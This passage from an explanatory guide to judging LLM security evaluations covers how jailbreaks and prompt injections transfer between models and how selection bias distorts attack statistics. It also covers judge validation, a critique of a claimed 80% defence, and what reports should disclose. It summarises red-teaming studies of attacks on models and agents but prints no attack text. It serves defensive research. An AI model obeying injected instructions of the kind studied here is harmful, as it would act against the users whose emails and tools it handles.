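Models can also be related through their training data. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes how developers train models on other models' outputs, and cites evidence that the new models keep recognisable traces of the old ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so studying only the most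 accurate ones may further reduce the variety among the models tested.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. By the formula for related prompts, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. The correlation for attacks could be quite different, but testing models from three companies doesn't guarantee three independent results.

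Related models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 12 models built from three base models with the same data recipe. Their average vulnerability was similar, from 0.463 to 0.512 on one set of harmful prompts. But between models with different bases, vulnerability to particular prompts correlated at 0.79 to 0.83, so a jailbreak that worked on one did not always work on another. An overall success rate may therefore carry over to a related model better than a list of successful attacks does.

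A small open model is a particularly risky substitute for a large closed one. It may resist an attack because it is too weak to follow the instructions, or comply because it had less safety training. Neither result would show how the large model would behave. Evertz and colleagues call this kind of unsupported extrapolation the surrogate fallacy.

### Attacks that transfer

Attackers use substitutes too. They can develop an attack on a downloaded model and then try it on a closed one. Dziemian and colleagues tested how well this works by taking 2,679 successful attacks from their prompt injection competition and rerunning them on every model in the competition and two others.

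The attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that worked against Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never against Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. These attacks show that success against an open model doesn't guarantee success against a closed one. Because the researchers chose only attacks that had failed to transfer, the set can't be used to estimate how often transfer fails.

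Selecting attacks that succeeded can also make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 attacks once each on a model, where 100 of them work half the time and the other 900 work 1% of the time. About 59 will succeed. If the researcher reruns those 59 on the same model, only about 25 of them, or 43%, will succeed again. A 43% success rate on a second model would therefore mean that the attacks work as well there as on the first. Researchers should compare the transfer rate with the success rate of a rerun on the original model rather than with 100%.

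Selection can also make a model look more vulnerable. The 2,679 attacks succeeded about 67 times against Opus 4.5, a rate of 2.5%. But the set included the 44 attacks chosen because they had already succeeded against Opus 4.5, and at least half of those worked again. Without those 44, the rate falls to about 1.7% or less. The effect is probably larger for weak models, which contributed more of the attacks.

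The difference between strong and weak models is also hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But the attacks on Opus 4.5 come from the minority of scenarios where any attack on it succeeded, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

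Counting similar attacks separately also exaggerates the evidence. One participant produced a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They are good evidence that a single idea can work widely, but they aren't 63 independent findings.

An evaluator can avoid the selection problem by fixing a list of attacks before testing any model, running the whole list several times on each model, and reporting the failures as well as the successes.

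### Shared mechanisms

Knowing why an attack works can be a better basis for generalising than knowing how many models it has worked on. A model that receives the user's request and an email as one stream of text may mistake instructions in the email for the user's, whoever trained it. This is a reason to expect that prompt injection is possible against an untested model that receives its input the same way. It doesn't predict the success rate, which also depends on training and safeguards.

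Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a more specific mechanism, that jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text internally. If so, models with similar representations should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They took a fixed list of 10,329 prompts and ran each one ten times on each of 20 open models from three families. They measured the similarity of two models by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as close to one another.

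Jailbreaks transferred well between all the highly similar models, but also between some dissimilar ones. The paper's 380 pairs of models include each pair in both directions, and every model appears in many pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with the same problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs when calculating their intervals.

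A correlation alone can't show that similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer, since similar models usually share other features too. Angell and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on three pairs of models from different families. They trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, and added the imitator's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data to preserve its safeguards. The two models' representations became more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated.

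This supports the mechanism more strongly than finding the same correlation in another 20 models would. But imitation changes more than a model's representations, and the experiment covers only three pairs of open models, so it doesn't establish that the mechanism explains transfer to the large closed models that many attackers care about.

Even a well-studied mechanism may not predict how a particular model will behave. Earlier researchers had linked refusal in open models to a single direction in the models' internal activity. Kaya found that the 4-bit copies shifted along that direction as expected, but so did copies whose refusals hadn't changed. Models can also share a mechanism in one respect but not in another. In four sizes of the small Pythia models, Trott found that a component that attends to the previous token appeared at a similar stage of training each time, but its position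 in the model varied.

A proposed mechanism is most useful when it predicts where a result should not hold. For example, if a defence works because the model has learned to distrust text from tools, it should stop working when the same text arrives in the user's message, and an evaluator can test whether it does.

### Choosing models and dating results

A firm choosing between two products needs to test only the versions of them it can buy. A researcher making a broader claim should first state which kinds of model it covers, then choose models that differ in developer, ancestry, size and training. Comparing two sizes from one family helps to show the effect of size, and comparing models of similar size from different families helps to show the effect of the developer. Tieman and Markou argue that the number of models, providers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail on the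 same attacks, so the researcher should also compare results attack by attack.

A researcher can further test the claim by holding back one model family. The researcher uses the other families to predict a range for the attacks' success rate on that family, writes the range down and then runs the attacks. If the measured rate falls outside the range, the claim should cover fewer kinds of model.

A result about a snapshot stays true after the provider withdraws the model, but other people may no longer be able to check it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. Evaluators can keep copies of open models. The host Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can confirm that a later test uses the same files.

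A result reported for a product name may no longer hold after the product's next update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language model systems, recommends measuring the share of requests whose outcome changed from one version to the next. Suppose 12 of the firm's 200 emails succeed before an update and 12 succeed after it, but 8 of the later 12 are new successes. The success rate is still 6%, but the outcome changed for 16 emails, or 8%, because 8 of the earlier successes now fail. The firm should compare this 8% with the change between two runs of the same version, since random outputs can also change verdicts.

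Claims that an attack is possible stay true for longer than claims about how often it succeeds. Prompt injection still works against some of the newest models, but success rates can change greatly between generations. In the transfer test by Dziemian and colleagues, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop comes from selection, because the set included attacks chosen because they had worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none chosen that way for Gemini 3 Pro.

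## Judging a published evaluation

The firm can't test every model and defence itself, so it has to rely on published papers too. Many security papers discuss their own weaknesses near the end, often under the heading "Threats to validity". A reader still has to check whether these passages cover the problems that matter and whether the remedies work.

### What 72 papers left out

Evertz and colleagues ran the snapshot experiments as part of a larger review of research on language models and security. They searched eight leading conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 and kept the 72 in which a language model was essential to the work. Of these, 38 studied the security or safety of the models, and 34 used models for tasks such as finding flaws in code. Two reviewers from a team of 15 read each paper independently, looked for nine common problems, and discussed their disagreements. The table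 counts the papers in which a problem affected the whole study.

| Problem | Papers affected | Of those, papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 53 | 0 |
| Test data that the model may have seen in training | 15 | 7 |
| Inputs too long for the model, so that part is cut off | 14 | 6 |
| Conclusions about models that nobody tested | 14 | 3 |
| One fixed or vague prompt for every model | 13 | 3 |
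| Training on text that other models wrote | 10 | 0 |
| Labels from a model that nobody checked | 8 | 5 |
| Results that depend on irrelevant features of the data | 4 | 1 |
| Training data from the internet with no check for tampering | 3 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one of these problems, fully or in part. Counting partial and likely cases, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems the reviewers found. The most common problem, an unidentifiable model, affected 73.6% of the papers, and none of them mentioned it. It is also among the easiest to prevent, since one line giving the model's version and access date is often enough.

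A paper with one of these problems may still have a correct result. For example, a missing version number stops other people from repeating an experiment, but the experiment may have been sound. Evertz and colleagues did not check whether fixing each paper's problems would change its conclusions, and they accept that some problems are hard to avoid. Researchers can't inspect a commercial model's training data, for instance, although they can say so.

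Other problems, such as cutting off long inputs, can clearly change a result. In three widely used collections of flawed code, about half of the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model with an input limit of 512 tokens or less. Such a model will miss a flaw that lies beyond its limit, however good it is at recognising flaws.

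### Leaked test data

Evertz and colleagues also measured how much leaked test data can inflate a score. They trained a small code model to recognise vulnerable functions, using 60% of each collection for training and 20% for the final test. They trained further copies with growing shares of the test functions added to the training data. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When a fifth of the test functions leaked, the score rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost in proportion to the leak. Leaking a fifth enlarged the training set by only about 7%, so more data is unlikely to explain the gain.

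Evertz and colleagues next tested seven existing models, four of them commercial, for leaks. They took 100 functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real flaws in well-known software, and 100 commit messages. They gave each model the first half of each item and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any item, even approximately. This surprised them, because the software is prominent and its code is public. They also found no pages from these projects in the web archives that OpenAI had listed as training data for GPT-3.

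They conclude that leakage is unlikely in this case but do not rule it out. Even with no successes in 100 tries, a model could have memorised up to about 3% of the items. A model might also have learned that a function is vulnerable without being able to recite it. The result is also weak evidence about attack prompts, which are often much shorter than functions and which many later test sets copy.

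A more general check is to compare a model's results on items from before and after the end of its training data. A clear drop on the newer items would suggest that the model had seen the older ones, provided that both sets are equally hard. (Evertz and colleagues write at one point that a drop may indicate the absence of leakage, which must be a slip.)

The review covers only eight conferences, and its keyword search may have missed papers. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Evertz and colleagues call this solid, though researchers usually call it moderate. The review also gives the share of papers with possible leakage as 65.2% in one place and 57% in another, and it reports 8 of 72 papers as 15.3% instead of 11.1%. These problems cast little doubt on the finding about unidentified models, because checking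 whether a paper names a version takes little judgement. But the papers it covers are from 2023 and 2024, so reporting may have improved since.

### Five common remedies

Recent papers do discuss randomness, the choice of models and the reliability of judges. Their remedies usually fix part of the problem.

**Temperature zero.** Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested whether models write safer code when a scanning program warns them about flaws. They ran every model at temperature zero. The model on their own server gave identical outputs each time, so they ran it once. Using temperature zero makes the experiment repeatable, but it doesn't show what users would get at a higher temperature, as Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge. They do report the setting. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, criticizes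 most papers for neither fixing the temperature nor reporting it.

Lunghi and colleagues reached their other two models through an API, where outputs varied even at temperature zero, so they averaged three runs. They acknowledge that the variation between runs is "only partly captured". Three runs can show that a result is unstable, but they give only a poor measure of how unstable it is. If the three totals follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anything from half to six times the observed one. Three runs can also easily miss rare successes, since an attack that works 10% of the time has a 73% chance of failing in all three.

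More runs don't make up for having few tasks either. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied whether security tests help models write safe programs. They had 2,705 results but only 31 tasks, and they write that these are "not 2,705 independent samples". Showing the tests to the model in advance raised the success rate by 19.3 percentage points on average, but no comparison was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. If they had mistakenly treated the results as independent, they could have reported a much firmer conclusion.

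In *Beyond Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes working attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. They name random outputs as their main threat to internal validity and say they mitigate it by "using consistent hyperparameters across experiments". Keeping settings such as temperature the same means they can't explain why one version of the system did better than another. But random variation remains, because two runs with the same settings can still differ.

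Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this, as Liang and colleagues point out. The provider of their remote model didn't support seeds and could change its servers without notice, so they archived the raw responses. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, used fixed settings and took five samples per task, which lets a reader see the variation. Their method trailed a simple prompt by 2.9% in one programming language, and they traced the whole gap to one of the nine tasks.

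Zhang and colleagues are more thorough about another weakness, their reliance on published results for two competing systems whose code wasn't available. They list the differences that could make this comparison unfair, and they ran a third competing system themselves under their own rules.

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, tests models of various designs and sizes on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, and concludes that "this broad evaluation mitigates threats to generalizability". Using several models guards against results that depend on a quirk of one model. But many AdvBench prompts are near-copies of each other, and the paper warns that model updates and commercial defences could change the result.

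An average over only a few models can also be very misleading. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tried the same 94 prompts on ten small open models. Four models were vulnerable to between 30.9% and 71.3% of the prompts, and the other six to none. A researcher who had picked three of the ten could have reported an average anywhere from 0% to 56%, and one in six of the possible choices would have given 0%. The zeros also need checking, because one of the six models was Llama 3.2 3B, which complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts in Kaya's tests. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so both figures may be right, but neither describes the model's resistance in general.

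Al Mamun and Uddin are more cautious. They added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to four open models, but state that one commercial model does not establish that their result holds across commercial model families.

**A validated judge.** *PISmith* (2026), which develops automated prompt injections, used GPT-4o-mini to decide which attacks had worked. Two people labelled 200 responses without seeing the model's verdicts, and the model agreed with them on 98%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against coding agents, used the same model as a judge, but its agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.53, compared with 0.92 for a committee of judges. The single model tended to miss successful attacks. A judge that works well on short answers may therefore work badly on long records of what an agent did.

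Even a good validation result needs careful reading. *PISmith* reports a false positive rate of at most 2% for its judge, whose four errors were all false alarms. That figure divides the errors by all 200 responses, but a false positive rate counts only the failed attacks. If half of the attacks had failed, the rate would be 4%, and with so few responses the true rate could be nearly 10%.

People may also disagree on the right answer. Lunghi and colleagues had two experts label 50 programs as secure or insecure, and the experts agreed on only 33. One called 30 programs secure and the other called 17 secure. The model judge agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other, so it was about as good as the available expert labels, but those labels were themselves uncertain.

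The judge should be independent of the defence. In all 12 comparisons on one benchmark, giving models a scanner's warnings significantly increased the share of programs that worked and triggered no warnings. A separate judge found a significant gain in security in only 2 of the 12. The models had often learned to avoid the scanner's warnings without making the program secure.

### "Our defence reduces attacks by 80%"

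Suppose a company offers the email firm a defence and claims that it "reduces attacks on language-model agents by 80%." Its paper describes one email agent running on three models. The researchers tried 100 public injection prompts on each model, once with the defence and once without it, and kept everything else the same. They used a model judge to count the successful attacks.

| Model | Successes without the defence | Successes with it | Reduction |
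|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 90% |
| Y | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 80% |
| Z | 10 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 40% |
| Total | 75 of 300 | 15 of 300 | 80% |

The defence reduces the number of attacks that succeed, not the number attempted. The 80% is a relative reduction, from a success rate of 25% to 5%, and a fall from 1% to 0.2% would give the same figure. Readers therefore need both rates.

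The reductions differ widely between the models. The 80% total depends mostly on X, which had the most successful attacks to prevent, and the plain average of the three reductions is 70%. The 80% is the wrong figure if the firm plans to use Z, where the change may be due to chance. Even if the defence stopped four attacks on Z and let no new ones through, a useless defence would produce a 4 to 0 split, in either direction, 12.5% of the time.

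The judge's errors could have made the defence look worse or better than it is. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 4% of failed ones in both conditions, the true reduction is about 95%. The judge might instead raise no false alarms, but miss more successful attacks with the defence because the defence makes the agent describe its actions more cautiously. If it catches 90% of successful attacks without the defence and 45% with it, the true reduction is 60%. People have to read some of the records from both conditions to tell which case applies.

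Running each prompt once estimates the risk from a single attempt. If 5% of single attempts succeed, the success rate over 25 attempts could be anywhere from 5% to 72%, so the claim doesn't cover attackers who keep trying. It also doesn't cover attackers who study the defence. The prompts were public before the company built its product, and its developers may have used them to tune it. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that stopped nearly all published attacks.

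The paper tested one email agent, so "language-model agents" is much too broad. Agents that write code or browse the web receive hidden instructions in other ways. The paper also doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. The firm may not want a defence that blocks a quarter of legitimate emails, even if the 80% figure is accurate.

The strongest sentence that this evidence supports is roughly:

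> We tried each of 100 public injection prompts on our test email agent, once with our defence and once without it, and a model judge counted the successes. The defence reduced successes from 40 to 4 on model X and from 25 to 5 on model Y. On model Z they fell from 10 to 6, which may be chance.

This is still a good result for X and Y. The company could strengthen it with little extra work by having people read the 90 records that the judge flagged and a random sample of the other 510. If they confirmed the counts, the company could drop the reference to the judge. It would need to test new attacks developed against the defence before claiming protection against determined attackers, and test other kinds of agent before claiming anything about agents in general.

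### What a report should disclose

Readers can make these checks only if the report contains the necessary details. The closest thing to official US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, released on 30 January 2026. Its voluntary practices cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers a different kind of test. "Uplift" means the extra ability people gain from using an AI system.

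AI 800-2 mainly covers measuring what models can do. In its comment on the draft, Princeton University quotes a remark that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness, and urges NIST to widen the scope. A best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out adversarial testing and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other documents, for guidance on agents. Anyone reporting a security evaluation therefore has to add details about the attacker. The table follows the order of the NIST draft and adds what a security claim needs, including the model and judge details that Evertz and colleagues recommend.

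| Stage | What to disclose | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The threat model, the success criterion and the exact claim | Whether the test measures what the claim describes |
| Test set | Where the goals and attacks came from, how many are separate ideas, and who used them during development | Whether the set is narrow, or familiar to the model or the defence |
| Target system | Model version or file hash, host, access date, numerical precision, instructions, tools, filters, temperature and input limit | Whether the result applies to the reader's own system |
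| Attack | Attempts per goal, stopping rule, computing budget, and what the attacker knew | Whether a low rate reflects a strong defence or a weak attack |
| Judge | Its version and instructions, and how often it agreed with people in each condition | Whether judging errors could explain the difference |
| Results | The outcome of every run, any exclusions, error bars, and performance on ordinary tasks | Whether chance, selection or lost usefulness could explain the difference |

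Excluding tasks from an evaluation can make a method look much more helpful than it is. Liang and colleagues first tried one benchmark on three tasks, chosen because the model failed on them or because the tests had something to correct. Feedback from the tests seemed to help a lot. When they included all 11 suitable tasks, the feedback was used in only 21 of 110 runs and repaired 4 programs. They left the three-task trial out of their main results and explained why.

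With the outcome of each run, readers can pair the results, group near-copies or apply different weights. The invented study has only 600 outcomes, so listing them would take little space.

### Withholding attack text

A full report would normally include the test items. Publishing any test's items lets outsiders find mistakes but shortens the test's useful life. Publishing attack text can also help people misuse a product before its provider has fixed it.

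Evaluators can often publish the attacker's goals without the attacks. A goal such as "Forward the latest invoice to an outside address" lets readers judge whether it belongs in the test, but doesn't reveal the wording that got past the defence. The report can also describe each attack's general type, length, language and place in the email, and give the number used for it in the table of outcomes.

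Other people can check the text of the attacks in confidence. Liang and colleagues included their hidden tests in the package for reviewers. An evaluator could do the same with attacks, and should also send them to the affected provider. Publishing a hash of the attack file would let anyone who later receives the file confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was made.

An outside body can also hold the test items and run the evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme will grade models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer any model that works with the programme's API and meets its criteria. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.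 A small set of test items can be unrepresentative even if it is kept secret.

The company selling the defence has no good reason to withhold its 100 prompts, since they are already public. If it later develops new attacks that get past its product, it should publish the success rate immediately but keep the attacks' wording confidential until it has fixed the weaknesses.
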